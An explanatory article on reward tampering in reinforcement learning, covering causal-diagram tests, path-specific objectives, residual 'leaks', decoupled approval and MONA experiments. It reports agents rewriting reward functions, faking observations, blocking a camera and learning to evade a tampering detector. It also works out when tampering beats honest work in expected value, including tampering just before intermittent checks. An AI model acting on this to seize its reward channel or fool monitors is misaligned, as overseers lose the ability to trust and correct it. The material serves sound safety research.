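# Does a Small Remaining Influence on Reward Give an AI Agent Only a Small Incentive to Tamper?

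## What is reward tampering, and how can a design remove the incentive for it?

In reinforcement learning, an AI program called an agent learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward. The designer sets up the reward so that an agent earns a lot of it by doing some task well, such as driving a car to an address or recommending articles that readers find useful. But an agent can sometimes raise its reward by interfering with whatever produces it. The agent might rewrite the program that calculates the reward, or feed that program false readings. Researchers call this reward tampering.

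One family of designs leaves tampering possible but tries to remove the incentive for it. The designer changes what the agent maximizes so that no causal path leads from tampering to a higher score. For several of these designs, there are proofs that the agent has no incentive to tamper once every such path is gone. The proofs do not cover a path that is weakened but not removed, and engineers may well leave one behind when they implement these designs. Even a weak path might determine what the agent does, because an agent in control of its own reward could perhaps collect far more than the task would ever give it, and a small chance of a huge reward can have a higher expected value than the certainty of a modest one.

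### Reward, return and the reward channel

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step t, the world is in some state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The world then moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. Each state carries a reward Rₜ. The agent maximizes its return, the total reward it expects to collect, which over an episode of m steps is the expected value of R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₘ.

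When a task runs for a very long time, designers usually discount future rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 percent of its face value. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, starting now, then has a return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 instead of infinity. Discounting thus limits how much a long run of reward can be worth, including one the agent has arranged for itself.

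*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designer has in mind, from the observed reward, which the agent actually receives. Textbook treatments assume that the two match. The observed reward depends on the reward channel, which consists of a reward function (in practice a program, often on a nearby computer), the sensors that supply its inputs, and the people or programs that update it. An agent tampers when it influences the reward channel to get more reward instead of doing the intended task.

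There are two kinds of tampering, depending on which part of the channel the agent reaches. In reward-function tampering, the agent changes the function. For example, a bug in some versions of the game Super Mario lets a player run arbitrary code by making the right sequence of moves, and a capable agent could use it to set the score directly. Reward-function tampering also includes interfering with the feedback that trains or corrects the function. An agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer might do this by learning to write its own update. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) describes a 2024 laboratory experiment in which Denison and colleagues trained language models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models went on to rewrite their own reward functions in under 1 percent of cases.

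In input tampering, the agent falsifies the reward function's information about the world without changing the function itself. For example, a self-driving car tampers with its inputs if it uses a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination without having gone there. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) give a small present-day example, in which they test language models in a text version of a garden where an agent can make dry tomatoes look watered. GPT-5-mini received an average observed reward of 13.26, while a hidden score for the real state of the garden was 3.41. This gap is consistent with an agent exploiting its observations.

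Both kinds of tampering differ from gaming a badly written reward function. In the same experiments, the models also ran a boat race that rewarded moving over arrow tiles, and GPT-5-mini kept stepping onto one tile and back again without ever going around the course. It got this reward without interfering with anything, because the function itself rewarded the wrong behavior. An agent with no incentive to tamper can still do this, so a designer who removes that incentive still has to write a good reward function.

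### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues use a gridworld as their running example, a small board on which the agent moves one square at a time. The agent can push rocks and diamonds by walking into them. It is meant to bring diamonds to a goal area and keep rocks out, so the intended reward at each step is the number of diamonds in the goal area minus the number of rocks there.

To make tampering possible, they put the reward function on the board. Two numbers, the reward parameters, fix what a diamond and a rock are worth:

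Rₜ = θ(diamond) × (diamonds in goal area) + θ(rock) × (rocks in goal area)

When the agent stands on a parameter's tile, that parameter flips between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both parameters to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. At the start these values are reversed, so the reward function rewards the agent for rocks. The designer hopes that the agent will visit the user, which corrects the parameters, and then gather diamonds. This requires the agent not to avoid the user and to stay off the parameter tiles.

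An optimal standard agent sets both parameters to +1 and then collects rocks and diamonds alike. If one diamond and one rock end up in the goal area, the agent observes a reward of 2 at every step, but the intended reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the result has no value to the user. If the agent had accepted the correction and brought in only the diamond, it would have observed a reward of 1 at every step.

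A second version of the board shows input tampering. The agent sees only four squares at a time, and the reward depends on how many diamonds appear in its latest view of the goal area. A special tile adds a fake diamond to the view, which stays there wherever the agent goes, like a picture taped over part of a camera lens. The agent earns the most reward by visiting that tile until all four squares show a diamond and then walking to the goal area, without having to move any real diamonds.

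### A test for incentives

Researchers use a causal influence diagram to show where the incentive comes from. This is a graph with three kinds of node, connected by arrows that never form a loop. Squares are the agent's decisions, diamonds are the rewards it maximizes, and circles are everything else. A solid arrow means that the first node can causally affect the second. A dotted arrow into a decision shows what the agent can observe when it decides.

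In the diagram for the board with parameter tiles, an action can affect later reward through two kinds of path. It can change the next state of the board, as when the agent pushes a diamond into the goal area, or it can change the reward parameters. Users care about where the diamonds are and hardly ever about the parameters themselves, so they want the agent to earn reward only through the first kind of path.

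An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could gain by influencing that variable as a means to reward. The exact definition needs a "what if" of a slightly unusual form, which Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, explain with a lecturer who is deciding whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects test results directly, and it also affects them by changing how many students attend. One can ask what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been with the lecture online. The answer isolates the part of the effect that runs through attendance. In general, let U be the total reward, X some variable, and X(d) the value X would take if the agent made decision d. There is a control incentive over X if, whichever optimal policy the agent follows, some situation can arise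 and some alternative decision d exists for which

E[U with X set to X(d)] ≠ E[U].

The left side changes the decision only as it affects X and leaves the rest of the agent's behavior the same. In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues express the same idea by giving the agent two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through X, and the other affects it in every other way. If the first copy affects the agent's reward, there is an incentive over X.

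Under this definition, an agent has an incentive to control a variable only if its decision can affect the variable and control over it would be valuable. An older definition required only the second condition. A chess program would score well if its opponent resigned at once, so under the older definition it had an incentive to control the resignation even when no move could bring it about.

That double requirement gives a simple graphical test. *Agent Incentives* (2021) proves that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path, one that follows the arrows, leads from the decision through X to a reward. On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the parameters lie on such a path. *MONA* (2025) proposes a training method that optimizes each action without regard to its later consequences. It uses the test to show that an ordinary agent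 has control incentives over all later states and rewards, while an agent trained by the new method has them only over those of the current step.

A diagram records which variables can affect which, but it contains no probabilities or sizes of reward. Those belong to the full model, a distinction that Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) stress in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*. Many different models share one diagram. If no path runs through X, none of these models contains an incentive over X, so the designer can rule the incentive out without knowing any of the numbers. If a path does run through X, the theorem shows that the diagram admits the incentive, which means only that at least one of these models contains it. The model that describes the actual agent may not. For example, if the reward function already gives the maximum reward in every state,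 the agent gains nothing by changing it, even though the diagram has the same arrows.

So a diagram can rule out an incentive, but it can never establish one or show how large it is. Suppose stepping on a parameter tile always flips the parameter in one version of the board, but does so only once in a billion attempts in another. Both versions have the same diagram. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the general point that a causal diagram doesn't specify the form of the mechanisms behind its arrows, so quite different reward formulas can fit the same diagram. *Incentives from a causal perspective* also acknowledges this limit. It describes graphical analysis of a related concept, the incentive to respond to a variable, as binary, and leaves measuring an agent's degree of influence to future work.

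### Scoring the future with today's reward function

If an incentive requires a path, a designer can get rid of the incentive by getting rid of the path. One way to do so goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who in 2007 was designing programs that could change any part of their own code, reward function included. His solution was to have the agent judge its plans by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization. Write Θₜ for the parameters of the reward function at time t, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) for the reward that this function gives to state Sₜ. At time k a standard agent maximizes the expected value of

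R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ₊₁) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ₊₂) + …

and the redesigned agent maximizes the expected value of

R(Sₖ₊₁; Θₖ) + R(Sₖ₊₂; Θₖ) + …

Only the subscripts on Θ have changed. The agent still predicts how the world will go under each plan, but it scores every predicted state with the reward function in force when it plans. The agent's actions can't alter Θₖ, because Θₖ is already fixed when it acts. On the board, diamonds initially count −1 and rocks +1. The agent gains nothing by flipping the diamond parameter, since a plan to flip it and bring in a diamond and a rock still scores −1 + 1 = 0 per step, while a plan to bring in the rock alone scores 1.

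How such an agent treats the user depends on what it assumes about its own later behavior. Once the user corrects the parameters, the agent will start to gather diamonds, which is worse according to its current reward function. An agent that takes this into account has a reason to protect that function, so it avoids both the user and the parameter tiles and keeps gathering rocks. In the diagram, a path still runs from the action through the future parameters and the agent's future actions to the states that the current reward function scores. The other variant removes that path by planning as if it would keep pursuing its current reward function whatever happens to the parameters. This agent leaves the tiles alone, passes the user, receives the correction and gathers diamonds as intended. The guarantee that it has no incentive to tamper depends on assumptions about what else the reward function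 can influence, and these can fail.

Freezing the reward function doesn't stop an agent from putting fake diamonds on its lens, since even a perfectly good function calculates reward from whatever input it receives. To address tampering with inputs, Everitt and colleagues discuss Bill Hibbard's 2012 proposal that the reward function score the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. An agent that has just covered its view with fake diamonds can still represent where the real ones are, because it needs accurate beliefs to predict what it will see once the view clears. A reward function that can read those beliefs correctly would not reward the fakes. One agent can have both remedies.

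### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) give a more general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They divide the state of the world into a part that is safe to optimize in the ordinary way, S, and a part they call delicate, Z. It is hard to write a good reward for Z, and an agent that deliberately works on it can easily do harm. For a system that recommends articles, Z could be the readers' preferences and S their loyalty to the site, which the system may fairly try to win by serving them well. For reward tampering, Z is the reward channel.

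A path-specific objective counts only the effects of an action on reward that run along permitted causal paths. To apply it, the designer chooses a default action, ā, that would leave the delicate part to develop in an acceptable way. Let Z(a) stand for the course that Z would take if the agent chose action a, and let U(a, z) be the total reward if the agent takes action a while Z follows the course z. An ordinary agent chooses the action a that maximizes

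E[U(a, Z(a))],

and an agent with a path-specific objective chooses the action that maximizes

E[U(a, Z(ā))].

In the second formula, the action still affects the safe part of the world, and reward through it. But Z now evolves as it would have under the default action, whichever action the agent is considering. The diagram for this objective has no arrows to Z from the agent's actions or from the safe part of the state. No directed path leads from the action to Z, so the graphical test rules out a control incentive over Z.

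In the rocks and diamonds example, suppose the default course is to walk to the user and stay there, which results in reward parameters of +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. If the agent flipped the parameters and brought in a diamond and a rock, it would observe a reward of 2 per step. But the objective uses the parameters from the default course, so this plan scores 1 − 1 = 0. The agent does better by bringing in only the diamond, which scores 1.

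To use the formula, the designer needs an estimate of Z(ā). The most principled way to get one is to simulate a trustworthy default policy and see how Z develops under it. If that is too hard, the designer can supply a rule for how Z normally changes or, most crudely, hold Z at its present value. Farquhar and colleagues point out that holding the reward function at its present value is current-reward-function optimization. Several other published proposals are also special cases of this approach. In one, the agent maximizes reward according to the reward function that the user would have arrived at if the agent had followed a safe policy.

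This approach doesn't change the agent's environment. Stepping on a parameter tile still changes the reward function and raises the observed reward. The agent may accurately predict this change and the size of the increase, but the prediction doesn't affect its choice because the quantity it maximizes excludes that increase. In a toy problem that Farquhar and colleagues built, an agent took a longer route to its goal, although it could have arrived sooner by pushing a person into a river. A lock on the reward channel, by contrast, tries to block tampering but leaves the agent's incentive to tamper in place.

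It also differs from forbidding the agent to affect the channel at all. An agent may change a variable without having any incentive to do so. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys a neighbor's car in the fire. He would not light the fire if he were sure to get the money anyway, but he would still light it if the car were sure to burn anyway. He therefore intends to get the payout, and destroying the car is a side effect. The graphical test for intention in this sense is the same as the one for an instrumental control incentive, and a path-specific objective removes only intended effects. The agent no longer influences the reward channel as a means to reward, but it may still disturb the channel by accident. The method is therefore safe only where such accidents are unlikely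 to do much damage.

The design removes the incentive only if the cut is complete, so Farquhar and colleagues require that the course the designer assigns to Z not depend on the agent's action, even indirectly. They find that an earlier method, proposed by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, does not meet this requirement. That method moves each agent in a population to a different environment at every step, so that the agent is not there to benefit from the changes it made. But the agents return to the same environments after a fixed number of steps, so the control incentive is, in Farquhar and colleagues' words, "only weakened, not removed".

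A residual leak is a weak link from the agent's actions, through the reward channel, to reward. It remains after a design was meant to remove it. The leak can be in the objective, if the supposedly fixed course of Z shifts slightly with the agent's actions. It can also be in the agent's model of the world, if the agent assigns a small probability to tampering raising the score it maximizes. In a causal influence diagram, a residual leak is a directed path like any other, so the graphical test cannot distinguish a leak too weak to affect the agent's choice from one that determines it.

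## How can a removed influence on reward partly survive?

A path-specific objective scores an action a by E[U(a, Z(ā))], where Z(ā) is the default course of the reward channel, so the agent's actual effect on the channel, Z(a), does not influence the score. A residual leak lets some of that effect influence the score. There are at least four kinds of leak, which differ in what is small: the probability that the leak works, its weight in the objective, the share of the time it stays open, or the amount by which it shifts the reward.

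### Four kinds of leak

A hidden route is a way of influencing reward that the designer overlooked and that the agent thinks might work. For example, in one version of the rocks-and-diamonds board, the designer has frozen the reward function, but the function counts diamonds with a scale under the goal area. The designer thought of the scale as part of the ordinary world, so the objective still counts effects that run through it. According to the agent's model, dropping a rock on the scale from the right side has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making it stick at its highest reading. The agent chooses by its own predictions, so its incentive doesn't depend on whether the scale would really stick.

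A mixed objective contains the uncut reward with a small weight. Suppose engineers notice that their new agent earns less observed reward than its predecessor, and to win back some of the loss they return a share w of the ordinary objective. The agent then maximizes

(1 − w) E[U(a, Z(ā))] + w E[U(a, Z(a))].

On the original board, flipping the rock parameter and bringing in a diamond and a rock scores 0 per step under the path-specific objective, 2 under the ordinary one, and 2w under the mixture. Bringing in only the diamond scores 1 under all three. With w = 0.01 the agent still prefers the second plan, but only because tampering earns so little reward on this board. For an agent that maximizes expected return, a 1 percent weight on the ordinary objective has the same effect as believing there is a 1 percent chance that the cut doesn't work at all.

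An intermittent leak occurs when the influence is removed on most steps but not all. Suppose a system scores the agent with a frozen copy of the reward function, but uses the live function on every hundredth step so that engineers can check that the two still agree. If the agent can't tell which steps these are, its incentive is the same as if the live function had a weight of 1 percent throughout. If it can tell, it can do the task most of the time, tamper just before each check and restore the function afterwards, giving up very little honest reward. Some changes to the channel also last, so an agent that tampers once may gain reward at every later check.

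A baseline leak arises when the course of the reward channel is treated as fixed but depends slightly on what the agent does. Suppose a company scores a recommendation system against its users' rating habits of the week before, because it assumes that a week of recommendations hardly affects them. The system can make users 1 percent more generous each week, and each week's baseline starts from the last, so after a year ratings are about 68 percent higher. The tampering works every time, but each step has a small effect, and the size of the incentive depends on whether these effects add up within the period over which the agent plans.

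### What the published designs take for granted

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent has no incentive to influence its reward function if it scores the future with its current function and plans as if that function will never change. The proof needs two assumptions about the world, each of which removes an arrow from the causal influence diagram.

The reward function must be private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's own actions. It isn't private if anyone else can read it. Suppose two companies run delivery robots that can inspect each other's code, and one robot shares its loading bay only with robots whose reward functions value sharing. The other robot could then make more deliveries by rewriting its own function to value sharing, and it has a reason to do so because its current function counts those deliveries. The cut removed the direct path from the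 future function to reward, but the function can still affect the state of the world through the other robot's behavior. The strength of this remaining influence is the probability the agent assigns to someone reading its function and responding.

The reward function must also be state-based, meaning that its score for a future state doesn't depend on which reward function will be in force by then. An incentive scheme could easily break this rule. For example, a function might award one point for each delivery plus a hundredth of the points awarded by whatever bonus scheme is in force at the time. The current function is then fixed, but it refers to a later one that the agent can alter. The result is a mixed objective with a weight of about 1 percent on the part the agent can still influence.

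Agents that take account of later changes to their own objective need a third assumption, that the reward function is uninformative about how the world works. Under all three assumptions, the only incentive such an agent can have regarding its reward function is to preserve it. But a user's corrections often carry information about the world. If a user changes a delivery robot's reward function whenever a road is about to close, the robot can learn about the roads from the changes. It may even gain by altering the function on its own to see how the user reacts. This is another hidden route, through what the agent learns. An agent that plans as if its reward function would never change avoids this route, because it assumes that it will not look at later versions of the function.

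Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. They recommend judging case by case how far each assumption fails and what the consequences are.

One remedy for input tampering is a reward function that scores the agent's beliefs, but it works only if the function reads those beliefs correctly. If the function misreads a few unusual belief states as signs of success, the remedy removes tampering's influence on reward in most situations but not in those states. Their rarity offers little protection, since the agent may be able to bring them about.

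In another of their designs, the agent treats what the user wants as an unknown but fixed quantity, and uses the user's feedback only as evidence about it. Because the quantity is fixed, the agent can't tamper with it. But people change their minds, and an agent that talks to its user can help to change them. If the objective changes with the user's wishes, the agent can influence its reward by persuading the user, and the design has a baseline leak.

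Farquhar and colleagues list several practical difficulties with path-specific objectives. The designer has to draw the causal graph, and in real settings it is often unclear which variables to include. If the graph is missing an arrow, the objective can leave in place an influence on reward that the designer meant to remove. If the reward adds up several signals and the designer wrongly places one of them in the part of the state that is safe to optimize, the result is a mixed objective, in which the agent's influence through that signal is not removed and the signal keeps its weight in the total.

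The designer also has to estimate effects that no experiment can measure, except in the simplest case of a single time step. The state of the world just after the first action, S₁, affects later reward in a permitted way, for instance because a diamond now lies in the goal area. It also affects the next state of the reward channel, which is the influence the designer wants to exclude. The path-specific objective is the reward that would result if S₁ had its value under the action a for the first effect and its value under the default action ā for the second, but in any real trial S₁ takes only one value. In a simulator, the designer can run the default action first, record what happens to the channel, and replay the recording while simulating the other action. Outside a simulator, the designer needs further assumptions about how the mechanisms work.

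An inaccurate estimate of the channel's default course restores the incentive to tamper only if the error varies with the agent's action. This can happen when the designer fits the estimate to data that the agent has helped to shape, which produces a baseline leak. If the estimate is wrong but stays the same whatever the agent does, the agent may pursue the task badly, but it gains nothing from tampering.

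To estimate or fix the course of the delicate part of the state, the designer must observe at least some of it, which is hard for psychological states such as beliefs. If the system uses the actual reading, which the agent can influence, whenever a proper record is missing, it has an intermittent leak. The last difficulty that Farquhar and colleagues mention is moral, since the designer must decide which parts of the state are delicate, and this determines what counts as a leak. A designer who thought readers' loyalty was as delicate as their preferences would also have to treat influence on reward through loyalty as a leak.

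### Would a capable agent know about a weak link?

A planning agent responds to a hidden route only if its model of the world includes that route. A very weak link might be missing from the learned model, in which case it could do no harm. Several theorems are relevant here because they relate how well an agent performs to how much it must know.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that copes with many changes to its environment. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment, and who has to make good decisions without trial and error. Suppose that the agent's regret, the amount by which its expected utility falls short of the best achievable, is at most δ after every change in a large family. They prove that, in almost all environments of the type they study, one can reconstruct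 an approximate causal model of the environment from the agent's choices alone. The error in each of the model's probabilities is at most γ(δ), which is zero for a perfect agent and grows in proportion to δ when δ is small.

A perfect agent's choices therefore reveal even the weakest causal link that matters to its utility. If the agent is imperfect, the reconstructed graph may omit links weaker than the margin of error. The theorem gives only a minimum for what the agent has learned. A good agent could be unaware of an omitted link, but it could also know about it, for instance from reading a description of its own reward system.

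Richens and Everitt also prove a converse, that an agent with a slightly wrong causal model can still choose well, with regret that grows in proportion to the error. An agent can therefore perform well even if its model includes a weak causal link that does not exist. A designer might close every path through the reward channel, and the agent might still assign a small probability to one of them being open.

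These results cover only decisions, such as classifying an image, that don't affect the environment variables on which utility depends. Tampering gains reward by changing the world, so the theorems don't cover it. Richens and Everitt expect that the results can be extended to such cases.

A later theorem does cover agents whose actions change the state of the world. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents that accept goals made up of several subgoals, to be reached one after another. Suppose that for every goal with up to n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Here δ is a failure rate and no longer an amount of utility. Let P be the true probability that some action in some state leads to a particular next state. One can then recover an estimate of P from the agent's policy, with an error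 of at most

√[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

Suppose a tampering action works with probability P = 0.001, and an agent with δ = 0.1 can handle goals of n = 100 subgoals. The formula allows an error of about 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would be well within the bound. The allowed error falls below 0.001 only when n exceeds about 2,200. If tampering works with probability 0.01, the allowed error falls below that probability when n exceeds about 220. A link that is ten times weaker therefore needs goals roughly ten times longer before competence guarantees that the agent's policy reflects it. Richens and colleagues draw the same general conclusion, that agents with imperfect performance or limited horizons need not learn improbable transitions, and that longer horizons demand more detailed models.

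They tested the method on agents in randomly generated environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The average error of the recovered model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though the agents failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption. They also prove that an agent which pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without learning anything about the transition probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the approach to agents that see only part of the state, and shows that goals combining just two alternatives are enough for the proof.

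An agent's ignorance of a link is a weak safeguard, however, because these error bounds for probabilities don't depend on what the link is worth. By definition, an agent's regret is at least the expected score it loses by overlooking a better plan. So if using a real link would raise the agent's expected score by more than δ, an agent with a regret of at most δ can't have overlooked it. Training that keeps regret low on a leaky objective therefore lets the agent miss only links that are hardly worth using. Actual training often leaves regret much higher, and an agent may never find a rare opportunity, but that protection comes from the agent's limitations and weakens as the agent improves.

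### A cut that keeps reopening

There are few experiments on partly closed channels, and most compare designs instead of varying the strength of a leak. The clearest case of a weakened incentive is context swapping, a method from Krueger, Maharaj and Leike that moves agents between environments. The agents eventually return to environments they have left, so the leak is intermittent.

Farquhar and colleagues tested it in a simulation with 10 types of user, 10 types of article and 20 environments. Small neural networks chose articles and received a reward of 1 for each click. Users who clicked became more loyal to the service, and all users became slightly more interested in whatever they were shown. Every 10 steps, copies of the best-performing networks replaced the worst. This selection favors networks whose earlier recommendations made their users easier to predict, so it gives the networks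 an incentive to shape preferences. For the path-specific versions, Farquhar and colleagues computed the selection scores as if the users' preferences had followed a default course.

Over 2,000 steps, the path-specific objectives reduced the change in users' preferences compared with no intervention, with little loss of accuracy. Context swapping looked effective at first, but its advantage didn't last. Constant moves initially slowed learning, and a network that has not yet learned to predict its users affects them less. Later, exposure to many environments acted as regularization, which kept the networks from fitting the quirks of one set of users too closely. Their predictions improved, and in this simulation better predictions change preferences more, because users who like a topic see more of it and come to like it even more.

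The later drift therefore does not measure the incentive that survived. Even a network that recommended articles at random, with no incentive, caused some drift. To isolate the effect of the leak, researchers would have to vary how often the systems return to the same users while keeping the systems' accuracy the same.

### Acting on one choice and learning from another

Decoupled approval is a 2020 design meant to keep an agent from gaining anything by tampering, even though the agent can reach every part of its feedback. At each step, the agent asks a supervisor about a possible action and receives an approval score instead of an ordinary reward. The score rates how good the action is, given its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to learn to choose the action with the highest approval at each step.

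If the agent always asks about the action it is taking, it still has an incentive to tamper. An action that inflates the approval score on its way from the supervisor will appear to have high approval, so training will make it more frequent. A decoupled agent draws two actions independently from its current policy π. It carries out one, a, and asks about the other, k. Training then changes how likely the agent is to choose k.

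Let D(s, k) be the supervisor's true approval of k in state s, and suppose that tampering adds an amount C to the number the agent receives. In the version of the method that uses policy gradients, which directly adjust the probabilities of actions, the expected update is

E[(D(s, k) + C) ∇log π(k|s)] = E[D(s, k) ∇log π(k|s)] + E[C] · E[∇log π(k|s)].

The term ∇log π(k|s) is the direction in which to change the policy's parameters to make k more likely. Its average over actions drawn from π is zero because the action probabilities always add up to 1. The last product is therefore zero, so tampering doesn't change the expected update, however large C is.

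The argument requires that C not depend on k. If the agent could rig the channel so that only questions about tampering received high marks, C would depend on k and the product on the right would not be valid. This would be a baseline leak, since the choice under evaluation was not supposed to affect the feedback. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* that many realistic forms of corruption violate the condition.

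Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where agents collect apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The feedback passes through pairs of blocks in the same world. The distance between the blocks in each pair encodes a number, which an agent can change by pushing or throwing a block. They counted an episode as tampering if the number the agent received ever differed from the true one by more than 10. The results for the main agents are as follows.

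| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Mean true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradients | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradients | 6% | 13.7 |
| Training on true rewards that the agent cannot alter | 6% | 14.8 |

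The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from tampering, so its 6 percent presumably reflects accidents, such as bumping into blocks on the way to an apple. Decoupled approval with policy gradients showed no visible excess over this rate. With Q-learning, which estimates a value for each action and picks the highest, the excess was 6 percentage points. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their neural network may have interfered with a correction the method needs to compensate for asking about some actions more often than others. Without this correction, tampering rose to 19 percent.

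Making agents short-sighted by training them only for immediate approval reduced tampering from 78 percent to 18 or 26 percent, even without decoupling. Adding decoupling cut the remaining rate roughly in half or better. Agents without decoupling still tampered when they came across the blocks on their way to apples, but they didn't take detours to reach them. These figures are averages over only two training runs per method, or three for ordinary reinforcement learning. The runs differed by less than 3 percentage points, except under ordinary reinforcement learning, where the spread was 20 points.

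The detector, by contrast, blocks tampering without removing the incentive for it. Uesato and colleagues trained a network to recognize tampering, penalized the agent according to the network's estimate, and ended the episode when the estimate passed 50 percent. The detector caught every episode with tampering by an ordinary agent that had not trained against it. An agent that had trained against it learned to move back and forth between the two blocks, shifting each a little at a time, and in 46 percent of episodes it tampered without the detector ending the episode. The result with the first agent therefore did not show that the channel was closed to other agents with the same incentive.

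### Approval that depends on outcomes

*MONA* also combines short-sighted training with a supervisor's far-sighted approval. The agent can still gain by misleading the supervisor within a single step. One test environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small gridworld with a hole, two boxes and a camera. The agent receives a reward of 1 for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 per step. The episode ends when the camera sees a box go in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes into the hole, so successful tampering earns about twice as much as not tampering.

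*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports figures from the result files that the MONA team released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5 percent of cases, and did the task as intended in 7.7 percent. Agents trained with MONA and exact approval, which came from a policy known to behave properly, never blocked the camera and did the task as intended in 99.9 percent of cases.

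Between these extremes, the MONA paper varied how many steps ahead the agent optimizes. With exact approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time did the task properly, and agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all. Even when the errors were large, there was still a horizon at which it performed well without tampering. Varying the horizon never leaves the agent a faint influence on reward to exploit, however, because rewards within the horizon count in full and rewards beyond it don't count at all.

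A leak reappeared when the researchers changed where the approval came from. In their loan experiment, a language model first rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decides on the loan from the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70 percent of the time. The model could therefore get more reward by encoding the nationality in the rewritten text. MONA prevented this when approval for the rewriting came from another model's judgment of the text. The researchers then based approval on what happened when a frozen copy of the decision-maker used the text. The agent learned to describe applicants of some nationalities more favorably than others, and this influenced the frozen copy, so that changing only the nationality on an application changed the decision. This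 is a baseline leak because the approval, which was supposed to replace real consequences, depended on the agent's action through a simulated consequence.

The MONA researchers describe several ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. In the first, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves and approves of actions that would help. Next, the overseer can estimate an action's value without seeing what follows, or leave the estimate to a better forecaster, such as a prediction market. Later methods use outcomes. The overseer can complete the task in a simulator, or let the AI system complete it there, and base approval on the result. In the last method, the overseer rewards the final outcome in the real environment, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. The researchers conjecture that as approval depends more on outcomes, observed reward rises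 and safety falls. The range is close to a scale of leak strength, but it only ranks the methods and gives no numerical values. The researchers left the work of mapping it in a realistic setting to others.

In March 2026 Heath began testing approval from learned models. Two simple classifiers estimated the probability that each action belonged to intended behavior and the probability that it belonged to reward hacking. The approval was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run the agent never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended in only 11.9 percent of cases.

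That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and most settings had only one run. Heath notes that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to tamper, so the absence of hacking may only reflect how little the agent had learned. MONA is also meant for cases where the overseer can't recognize the hack, but Heath's second classifier was trained to recognize it, and its estimate counted against the agent. Even a longer run would therefore partly measure how well the classifier detects hacking. The conjecture remains untested. Testing it would require training agents long enough to master both the task and the camera trick, under several forms of approval that depend on outcomes to different degrees.

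## Does the incentive to tamper shrink as the leak shrinks?

As a leak closes, the amount an agent can gain by tampering shrinks smoothly to zero, provided that the reward it could seize has a fixed size. But an agent that always takes the option with the highest expected return keeps tampering at every opportunity until the leak's strength falls below a threshold, and then it stops completely. That threshold may be a third or a millionth, depending mostly on how much reward a seized channel would deliver.

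### A choice between two plans

Consider an agent that chooses once between doing its task and attempting to tamper. Doing the task brings the honest return, h. An attempt succeeds with probability ε, the leak strength, and then brings the seized return, M, which is larger than h. If the attempt fails, the agent goes back to its task, but it has lost some time or reward and ends up with h − c, where c is the attempt cost. The expected return from an attempt is

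εM + (1 − ε)(h − c).

Subtracting h, which the agent gives up by not simply doing the task, leaves the net gain:

ε(M − h + c) − c.

With no leak at all, the net gain is −c, because the agent pays for an attempt that cannot work. The gain rises in a straight line as ε increases, and it reaches zero at the switching point,

ε* = c / (M − h + c).

Tampering has a higher expected return than the task only above ε*. The following table gives an example with an honest return of 10 and an attempt cost of 1.

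| Seized return M | Switching point ε* | Net gain from an attempt when ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1/3 | −0.97 |
| 1,000 | 1/991, about 0.001 | 8.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 1/999,991, about 0.000001 | about 9,999 |

A 1 percent leak is much too small to motivate tampering when tampering yields a reward of 12. It is about ten times as large as necessary when the reward is 1,000, and about 10,000 times as large as necessary when the reward is a million.

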